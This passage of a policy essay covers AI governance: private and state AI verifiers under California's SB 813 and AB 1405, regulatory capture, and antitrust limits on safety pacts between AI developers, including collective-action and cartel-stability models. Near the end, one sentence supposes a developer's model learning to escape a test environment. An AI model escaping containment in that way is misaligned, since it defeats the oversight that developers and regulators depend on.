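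Ball wants private regulators to oversee each company as a whole instead of each model. Developers change their models almost weekly, and some legal thresholds missed the first reasoning models because legislators wrote the thresholds before such models existed. A private regulator could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the government would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a private regulator had become too lenient.

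### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California's bill SB 813 began as something close to Ball's bargain. In April 2025, it offered immunity from civil suits over harm caused by AI that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation where Ball had been a fellow, as the bill's source. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

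The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither the immunity nor the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its text, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the legislature's digest of a second law, on AI auditors, that became law the same day.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the verifier | The state's Government Operations Agency designates "independent verification organizations", under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The same agency registers AI auditors, in a registry due by 1 January 2029 |
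| Who pays | The assessed company may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result | Auditors pay the agency an annual registration fee |
| Is approval compulsory? | No, and developers don't have to hire a verifier | Yes, for anyone who audits a company's compliance with state AI law |
| What follows from an audit | No automatic penalty. A court can treat the audit as relevant evidence | The company gets a signed report. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and face referral to the Attorney General |

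SB 813 keeps industry at arm's length. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it decides on the criteria itself. The engineers can explain what is technically possible, but they cannot veto anything.

The law is much weaker on what verifiers can achieve. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "landmark law" that establishes independent evaluations, but also describes the framework as voluntary. The verifiers' annual reports to the legislature must cover their methods, governance and funding, but don't have to include what they found at any company.

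Ball would reward developers for accepting oversight, while Amodei would require them to accept it. California dropped the reward without making oversight mandatory. A developer facing a lawsuit could still use a good audit in its defence, and a large customer might insist on one, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to order an audit.

### Whether public agencies can do the job

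Public agencies may not have enough staff. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that salary, the registry's budget would pay for 12 to 25 people, who would register auditors rather than test models.

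Defenders of public regulation can reply that a lack of money is a political choice. Congress could charge developers a compulsory fee, much as the federal regulator of national banks pays its examiners from fees on the banks. The banks can't withhold the fee if they dislike an examiner. An agency could also license outside testers and keep a smaller expert staff to check their work. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

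A statute could solve the access problem more directly by requiring developers to open their internal models and records. But access and legal powers don't help if supervisors hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. An AI law would need to specify what happens after a bad finding, and by when. Amodei's fifth principle partly does this by making an agency block a model that lacks the required safeguards.

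Developers may also write documents for the regulator that barely reflect how their staff work. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of having one safety framework for California's transparency law and another "for real". An agency that only received reports could not compare the paperwork with what staff do, but an embedded evaluator could.

Congress may not pass any regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and say that AI will be a top priority. Cohen still expects Trump to veto any regulation, and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override him is possible but unlikely. States can act in the meantime, though in California a fairly ambitious bill has just become a voluntary scheme.

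### Verifiers who depend on developers

Karpf asks who would pay an embedded evaluator. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Hot Air goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its associates built or funded the only organisations able to do the auditing, and that the auditors are therefore legally but not functionally separate. This is overstated, since Amodei would allow evaluators to come directly from the government, but the worry about a small, closely connected field is reasonable. METR's November finding doesn't settle whether that worry is justified, because fast AI-assisted progress alarms regulators but also attracts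 investors.

The best remedy is to separate paying for verification from choosing the verifier. A public agency could collect the levy, assign evaluators to companies and rotate them every few years. It could also bar evaluators from taking a job with a company they had recently examined. An earlier version of AB 1405 included a 12-month ban like this. According to its digest, the final law forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during their part in the audit, so they could apply the day after it ended.

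Financial auditing offers a compromise. After Enron, Congress let companies go on paying their auditors, but it created a public board to inspect the audit firms and barred the firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. It also required a one-year gap before a member of the audit team could take a senior finance job with the client. AI is harder to inspect this way because AI testers lack the detailed common standards that accountants have. Strict rules on moving between jobs would also make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts. A government that wants its evaluators to be both skilled and independent will probably have to pay them close to industry salaries.

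### When a developer proposes the law

A developer that asks Congress for a law is lobbying, even if the law is good. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of Amodei's principles but thought Anthropic should be judged by its actions. He said it had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm.

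Both provisions conflict with what Amodei proposed in an essay a month later. He would leave the states largely free to go further, and his fifth principle would let an agency block a model before the danger was imminent. A change of mind is possible, and Amodei had already written in June that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". Bullock didn't find an innocent explanation plausible and predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills. David Sacks complains instead that rules of this kind favour incumbents.

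Supporters of public rules don't have to decide whether Amodei is sincere. He has no formal role in the decision, so legislators can take the parts of his proposal they like, such as mandatory testing, and make the waiting period longer or the liability stricter. The greater risk is that legislators have nobody to write their own draft, so they start from a company's and argue only about its details.

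Bullock suggested a test in which someone writes the strong federal bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the plan as possible one of his top priorities, so the new Congress could find out fairly soon.

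## The case against coordination among rivals

Developers could make agreements with one another even under strict public rules. Antitrust law, the American law against cartels and monopolies, limits such agreements, and two groups of critics oppose exempting AI companies from it. The two groups disagree about much else, including whether AI needs strong regulation.

### Deregulators and anti-monopolists

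David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, dislikes both AI regulation and cartels. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and Altman agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most capable models, so they could slow down without an antitrust waiver, a regulator's approval or evaluators to police companies that are further behind. He thought they already had commercial reasons to do so, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer predictable products.

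Two days later Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told an audience at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

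Ferguson and Sacks see the market differently. In August, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to almost weekly releases from four companies, thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling, and worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. If he is right, an expensive rule could do real damage by keeping out existing challengers. If Sacks is right about the duopoly, there are fewer challengers now, but a rule might still discourage later ones.

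Sacks's advice also has a legal problem. He told the two companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it". Either company may decide on its own to slow down, but an agreement between them to do so might violate antitrust law.

Anti-monopoly writers want strong public rules and no cartel. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that several layers of the AI industry are highly concentrated, and that an unregulated oligopoly would harm the economy, national security and politics. They expect competition rules set in advance to work better than antitrust suits brought afterwards. Such a rule could require a cloud company to serve competing AI developers on equal terms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse".

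A law requiring testing would split these allies. Sacks would probably call it regulatory capture, while an anti-monopolist could welcome it as the alternative to a private agreement among rivals.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

Ferguson's suspicion goes back to George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over new competitors' entry, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. For AI, the critics worry mostly about control over entry.

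He explained the outcome by comparing what each side has at stake. A rule that costs every household two dollars a year may be worth millions to each firm it protects. The firms will hire lobbyists and support helpful politicians, while hardly any household will find the bill worth reading. The rule can therefore pass even though the public loses more than the firms gain.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used a lot of them. They also tended to allow heavier trucks where railway freight travelled long distances and trucks therefore took less business from the railways. One would expect this pattern if the limits reflected the strength of the interested groups.

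Stigler's theory gives officials a reason to examine who would gain from a testing law, but they still have to judge the law on its merits. The theory doesn't imply that every rule an industry supports is bad, or that regulation always helps the industry. Stigler himself cited heavy taxes on whiskey as a burden its makers didn't want.

### A $20 million compliance bill

When a safety rule protects incumbents, it usually does so through fixed costs, which are the same for large and small companies. Suppose a testing law costs every developer $20 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend 50%. The large developer could support the law and still gain more than it spent on compliance if the small one left the market.

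The real bill could be much larger. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or five times the small developer's revenue. A small developer would need less evaluation because it has fewer models and staff to inspect, but it would still need secure systems, lawyers and people who can run the tests, and those costs don't shrink in proportion to the developer's size.

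European privacy law provides some evidence of this effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology companies that websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services around May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these vendors by about 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop smaller vendors, and the market became about 17% more concentrated. The number of vendors recovered by the end of the year, so the episode supports the worry about incumbents but doesn't show how long their advantage lasts.

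Legislators can exempt small developers. California's transparency law, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Applying the same line to the invented $20 million bill gives these shares of revenue:

| Developer's annual revenue | Everyone must comply | Developers below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% | 0% |
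| Just over $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The exemption protects the start-up, whose situation was the most sympathetic part of the argument. But the cost would still take 20 times as large a share of a medium-sized developer's revenue as of the giant's, and the developer would face the full $20 million as soon as it outgrew the exemption. It might decide to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

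Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A company with almost no customers can train a powerful model on its investors' money. Thinking Machines, for example, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product. Exempting such a company could leave a dangerous model untested even though the company could easily afford to pay. For Thinking Machines, $20 million would have been 1% of what it raised.

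Basing the duties on what a model can do, or on the computing power used to train it, handles this better. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing only for frontier models above a computing threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Most start-ups build products on other companies' models, so they would pay nothing.

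A challenger would still start paying for compliance just when it began to threaten the leaders. This is defensible if its model is as dangerous as theirs, but then the choice of threshold matters a great deal. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. Scaling duties to capability therefore answers most of the fixed-cost argument only if whoever sets the scale has no competing product.

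### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover most business contracts, so the courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. The analysis has three steps, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies to AI developers:

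1. **The court looks for an agreement.** A developer that pauses on its own hasn't agreed with anyone, even if competitors notice and pause too. The agreement doesn't have to be written down, though, and a shared understanding can be enough.
2. **It asks whether the agreement belongs to a type that courts condemn outright.** Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually break the law *per se*, which means that the court won't listen to their reasons.
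3. **If not, it applies the "rule of reason".** The court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition, looking at the facts of the industry. Most antitrust cases end up here.

The difference between the second and third steps often decides a case. An agreement to slow down AI development looks like a limit on output, because the companies would promise to develop or release less than they otherwise would.

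Courts do make exceptions. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit because sports teams need some common rules to have a product, though it still ruled against the NCAA. Developers could argue that judges have no experience with AI safety pacts and should look at the facts before condemning one. They would struggle to argue that their product depends on cooperation, since they already sell competing models without it.

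### Safety as a defence

A court could still strike down a safety agreement even if it applied the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended an ethics code that stopped engineers from competing on price for a project. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so an industry couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was too dangerous.

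Developers who say that racing makes them cut corners on safety are making nearly the same argument as the engineers. The Supreme Court also rejected a similar argument in 1990, from lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants and had collectively refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said better pay would mean better legal representation, but the Court held that their boycott was illegal *per se*.

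Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that followed a failed test, because AI's risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people who have no dealings with the developers. The argument is reasonable, but bridge collapses also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the developers would have to persuade a judge that the scale of the danger changes the legal principle.

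Few companies would want to risk an antitrust suit over a pact with rivals. Someone who wins a private suit can normally recover three times the damage suffered, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pact. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress.

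Critics of coordination can reply that this is how the law should work. If reducing competition would make AI safer, elected legislators should decide how much to reduce it. A developer that obeyed a law requiring it to stop training wouldn't be conspiring with its competitors, which is why Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. Public supervision can also protect coordination from antitrust challenge. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that brokers' fixed commissions were immune because the Securities and Exchange Commission had power over them. However, the White House's plan to put that agency in charge of AI testing stalled.

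### Partial protection for research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement risk paying only actual damages instead of triple. The Act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research results. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that it excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress could add a narrow, temporary exception for limits that respond to a particular danger.

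In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that write standards. An organisation qualifies only if its procedures are open, balance the affected interests, allow appeals and aim for consensus. A Standards Authority controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble meeting those conditions unless its founders gave up much of their control. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so a company could still be sued for packing a vote, as in the *Allied Tube* case.

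A company can also describe a proposed collaboration to the Justice Department and request a "business review letter", in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The department has recently started issuing these letters again, according to *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026). The FTC can give advisory opinions. Neither document stops a competitor or customer from suing, but either would help reassure a nervous board.

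There has been no general guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Those guidelines had a "safety zone" for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading AI developers would almost certainly have exceeded that limit. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. The comment period closed in May, but AI Central wrote in July that the agencies hadn't issued a replacement.

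The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and looser "concerted practices", so an industry body's recommendation can break the law too. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that European officials don't need to prove a formal agreement. An otherwise illegal arrangement can be lawful if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The EU also has a standing exemption for joint research, but the exemption generally doesn't allow competitors to limit output.

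### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Applied to the agreements that developers have discussed, American law produces roughly this ranking:

| Agreement | Likely risk | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Low | Adding customer names, costs, release dates or product plans |
| Developing common safety tests | Fairly low, if each developer decides what to do about the results | Excluding competitors, or choosing tests that favour the authors' models |
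| Setting a joint threshold for release | Uncertain | Promising not to release a model that fails, with penalties for anyone who does |
| Slowing down together | High, and possibly illegal *per se* | Agreeing on dates, limits on computing power or a halt to certain research |

Cybersecurity provides a precedent for the first row. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law in 2015. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

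Developers need to be careful even when sharing information. A description of a jailbreak is technical, but developers that warn one another about accounts suspected of distillation are sharing information about customers. If they then agreed to cut off the same accounts, a plaintiff could call the agreement a boycott. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined in April to comment specifically on cooperation over distillation and said that officials were monitoring the field.

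The risk of common tests depends on what happens after a model fails. If each company decides for itself whether to release it, the test gives customers and regulators better information, which is good for competition. If the companies agree on a release threshold, passing the test becomes a condition for selling. The developers could call the threshold a safety standard, and a rival could call it an agreement to keep products off the market. I expect a court would look closely at who set the threshold and whether a company could ignore it.

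The risk of a joint slowdown also varies with its design. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. Felstead compares four versions of their scheme:

- If every developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
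- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could easily treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one developer's failed test would still stop another's work, so it might count as a joint restraint.
- If a law requires the pause, the antitrust problem disappears.

A private pact among developers needs clear commitments, inspections and penalties, or a company could quietly break it, but these features would also give a plaintiff excellent evidence that an agreement existed. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises on such arrangements, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Joint research is much safer legally, but it gives a company no assurance that its competitors will wait.

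Antitrust law can stop rivals from agreeing to slow down, but it generally can't stop them from lobbying together. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways hadn't broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers. AI developers may likewise lobby together for a law that raises their competitors' costs. Antitrust law therefore offers only limited help to people who fear regulatory capture.

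### Amodei's request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between developers were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. According to The Indian Express, he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

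Those words cover much less than his plan. Conversations about safety are mostly at the low-risk end of the ranking, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI said he didn't think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed a waiver to have them. But Amodei had also suggested that coordination could limit the computing power used in training, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver for conversations wouldn't clearly protect an agreement on any of these, and one broad enough to do so would cover the core of how developers compete.

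*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's "narrow" waiver and this broad exemption may come from different companies or different stages of the discussion. Either way, legislators would need to see the text before accepting that a waiver is narrow.

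Current and former officials mostly thought the companies didn't need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, his counterpart at the FTC, also thought existing laws were sufficient. Mondaq mentions reports that the Justice Department was considering updated guidance.

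This answered the request for safety conversations fairly well but the request for a slowdown much less well, since a meeting doesn't change the ruling in *Professional Engineers*. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Much depends on whether that work includes agreeing to slow down.

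Smaller companies objected as well. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" couldn't write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with the companies he criticised, so he has an interest too, but a smaller competitor is also the most likely victim if those companies abuse a waiver. Some lawmakers shared the concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

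Amodei's November principles would put a public agency in charge of pacing. If Congress enacted that part of the plan, developers would need a much narrower waiver.

### The Chamber of Commerce's panel

On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The Chamber regularly puts questions to a panel, and in July *The Prompt* (2026) asked what new guidelines on collaboration should address.

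The experts' most common answer was that developers don't need an antitrust exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. Several recommended business review letters or advisory opinions. One thought a standards organisation could handle safety under existing law. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives don't keep the public safe.

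The experts disagreed about whether courts could consider safety. One was content with the rule of reason but noted that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevented officials from accepting less competition in exchange for greater safety, and feared that other social goals would soon receive the same treatment. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination instead of guidance.

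The Chamber refers to "most respondents" without saying how many there were, and it quotes seven answers without names. It also chose the experts and framed the two options it offered them, so the answers don't show what share of antitrust experts hold each view. Support for guidance suits the Chamber, because businesses of all kinds like to know in advance what the agencies will tolerate. The answers are still informative as a collection of arguments, and even a business lobby's own panel showed little enthusiasm for an exemption.

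### Safety talks without an exemption

Hanley and Rao want to keep safety talks between developers, but structure them until "real leadership arrives in Washington". For them, then, private cooperation is a stopgap until there are public rules.

The practical advice in Mondaq is compatible with that aim, although it comes from lawyers who advise companies. Applied to AI, it would mean roughly the following:

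- The companies define the subject narrowly. They might meet about a particular vulnerability, but not about "responsible deployment" in general.
- They exchange technical facts and leave out prices, customers, costs and product plans.
- Each company decides independently whether to delay or change its model.
- They set rules for who can take part and how the group makes decisions.
- They check whether the arrangement would shut out a competitor, for instance by keeping a useful safety test from it.

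An anti-monopolist would probably want more, such as a government observer and minutes open to officials. Ferguson and Sacks would have less reason to object to such talks than to an exemption, because the talks create no barrier to entry. But the talks can't bring about the slowdown that Amodei wants. If a developer warned the others that its latest model had learned to escape a test environment, any of them could still release a similar model the next day.

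## What a concentrated market does to lobbying and to safety cooperation

Only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI industry body could be unusually good at safety cooperation or at lobbying. Two ideas from the economist Mancur Olson help in working out which is more likely.

### Olson on small groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson asked why people who share an interest so often fail to act on it. Suppose 1,000 wheat farmers would all gain from a tariff on imported wheat. If the tariff passes, each farmer benefits whether or not he helped pay for the lobbying, and his contribution is too small to decide the result. A farmer who considers only his own finances will therefore free-ride. If they all do, nobody lobbies, even though the tariff would be worth far more to them than the lobbying would cost.

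A small group can overcome free-riding if one member gains so much that it is willing to pay the whole cost alone, which Olson calls a "privileged" group. The members may also be few enough to notice who isn't paying and put pressure on them. Either way, the biggest member tends to pay more than its share and the smaller ones less than theirs. Organisers of a large group have to offer something that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance, or get the state to make membership compulsory.

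Olson thought this explained why business is so active in politics. Business as a whole is a very large group, but it divides into industries, some of which have only a few big firms. Hansen, Mitchell and Drope (2005) point out in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* that he didn't think such an industry even needed an association, because one large firm could find it worthwhile to lobby by itself.

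In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Olson's and Stigler's arguments to technology and expects new AI statutes to favour incumbents. He would rather let courts apply existing fraud, negligence and contract law.

### Large in the industry, small in society

Olson's second idea comes from *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), which considers what organised groups do to everyone else. If a group that earns 1% of a country's income wins a favour that makes the country poorer, it keeps the whole favour and bears about 1% of the damage. It comes out ahead unless the damage is more than 100 times the gain. A group that earns half the country's income would stop seeking such favours much sooner, because it would lose money on any that cost the country more than twice what the group gained. Olson called the second kind of group an encompassing organisation, meaning one that makes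 up so much of society that it bears much of the harm its own demands cause.

An association of frontier developers could include every company in the industry and still be a narrow group in this sense, because most of the people an AI accident might hurt work outside the industry. Merging all the developers into one company would end free-riding among them, but the merged company would still count only its own losses.

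AI developers have a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, since it could kill everyone, including them. Some people in the industry would argue that this is all the incentive they need. But a purely self-interested executive would consider only the risk to his own life, not the risk to billions of other people. He might accept a small chance of catastrophe to avoid a large chance of being overtaken by a rival, when the public would want him to refuse.

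### A precaution and a lobbying campaign

Suppose an accident would cost the AI industry $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion, and a certain precaution would make it 2 percentage points less likely. The precaution would save the industry $400 million on average (2% of $20 billion). A developer with a quarter of the industry would get $100 million of that, and one with a fortieth would get $10 million.

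If the precaution costs $50 million, a concentrated market is clearly better for safety, because the large developer will pay for it alone, though the small one won't. An industry of 40 equal firms might never take it, because each firm would gain only $10 million and would wait for the others. Together they would pass up a net gain of $350 million.

Now suppose Congress is considering a rule that would cost the industry $2 billion and be worth $10 billion to outsiders. A $50 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by 20 percentage points, so the campaign is also worth $400 million to the industry. The shares are the same as before.

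| | Precaution | Lobbying campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 million | $50 million |
| Average gain to the industry | $400 million | $400 million |
| Gain to a developer with a quarter share | $100 million | $100 million |
| Gain to a developer with a fortieth | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average effect on outsiders | They gain $4 billion | They lose $2 billion |

The large developer would pay for both the safety precaution and the lobbying campaign. Its accounts don't show the effect on outsiders, so they don't distinguish one from the other.

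Because the industry isn't encompassing, it may reject precautions that would benefit society as a whole. Suppose the same 2-point reduction instead cost $1 billion. Society would save $4.4 billion on average, but the industry would save only $400 million, so it would refuse the precaution even if developers cooperated perfectly.

Liability could fix part of the problem. If courts made the developers pay $30 billion of the outsiders' losses, an accident would cost the industry $50 billion, and the precaution would just pay for itself. This is the best argument for Dickinson's reliance on general law, although it works only if the companies would still have $50 billion after the accident. The largest developer would also gain just $250 million from a $1 billion precaution, so it would still need the others to share the cost, which an industry body could arrange.

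The example makes safety cooperation look easier than it is, because it treats a precaution only as an expense. Many precautions also involve delay, and a developer that waits alone loses customers to those that don't. Lobbying doesn't lose a developer any customers. A company also has to repeat a precaution with every new model, whereas a defeated bill may stay defeated for years. Opponents of the lobbying might reduce that 20-point chance to nothing, but where they are weak, a concentrated market more reliably helps developers lobby than it helps them take precautions.

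### How many firms can keep an agreement

Economists have a standard method, designed for cartels, for calculating when rivals will keep an agreement that each is tempted to break. In the simplest version, a few identical firms sell the same product, and the price falls steadily as they produce more. If they agree to limit their output, the price rises. But each firm could earn still more by secretly producing extra while the others held back.

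In an example with two firms, the units are chosen so that each earns 64 a year under ordinary competition. If both keep an agreement to restrict output, each earns 72. If one cheats, it earns 81 that year, but its rival finds out and they go back to competing permanently. Compared with keeping the agreement, the cheat gains 9 once and loses 8 in every later year.

Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much the firm values later years. The discount factor measures this as the value today of a dollar expected next year, so a factor of 0.9 means 90 cents. With a gain of 9 and a yearly loss of 8, the firm gains nothing by cheating if the factor is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

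For *n* firms, let *M* be the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of making one unit. Each firm then earns *M*²/(*n* + 1)² under competition, *M*²/4*n* under the agreement and *M*²(*n* + 1)²/16*n*² in the year it cheats. The lowest discount factor at which they all keep the agreement is

(*n* + 1)² / ((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*)

| Number of equal firms | Lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement |
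|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.75 |

The threshold rises because each firm's share of the agreed profit gets smaller while the gain from cheating stays large. In the same units as before, a member of a ten-firm cartel earns about 14 a year by keeping its word and 44 by cheating.

A firm's discount factor depends on interest rates and on whether the firm expects the competition to continue. If only interest rates mattered, all of these thresholds would probably be easy to meet at ordinary rates. But suppose a developer discounts next year's profit by 10% and also sees a 40% chance that the race will be over by then, because somebody has won it or the government has stepped in. Its discount factor is then about 0.55, which is high enough for a pact between two firms but not among three.

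The model assumes that the firms are identical, their costs don't change, no newcomer can enter, and everyone spots cheating after one period. If it took three years to discover a secret training run, the cheating firm would earn three years of extra profit, and the agreement would be much harder to keep. Economists have also built models of repeated competition in which the threshold doesn't depend on the number of firms. The exact figures therefore shouldn't carry much weight in a debate about AI.

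The same comparison between a gain now and losses later applies to a safety pact. Fewer firms make it easier to sustain a joint testing standard for the same reason that they make it easier to fix prices. The size of the gain from cheating matters at least as much. If cheating on a slowdown let one of two developers automate its research first and earn 500 instead of 81, with the other figures unchanged, the threshold would rise from 0.53 to 0.98, a level of patience that practically no company has.

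The comparison also gives antitrust officials a reason to worry. In the cartel example, restraint raises the firms' earnings from 64 to 72. A slowdown that also let developers charge higher prices would be easier to sustain than one that only cost them money. So the pacts most likely to last without outside enforcement include those that harm customers, and a pact's survival is weak evidence that it does much for safety.

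### Do concentrated industries lobby more?

If Olson was right about small groups, companies in concentrated industries should be more active in politics. The evidence for this is weak. Hansen and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found none in which concentration consistently predicted what individual firms did. They then looked at the Fortune 1000 companies and the largest foreign investors in the United States during the 1999–2000 election cycle. About two-thirds of them were politically active. They tried several measures of concentration, in case earlier researchers had defined the markets badly, and still found little support for Olson.

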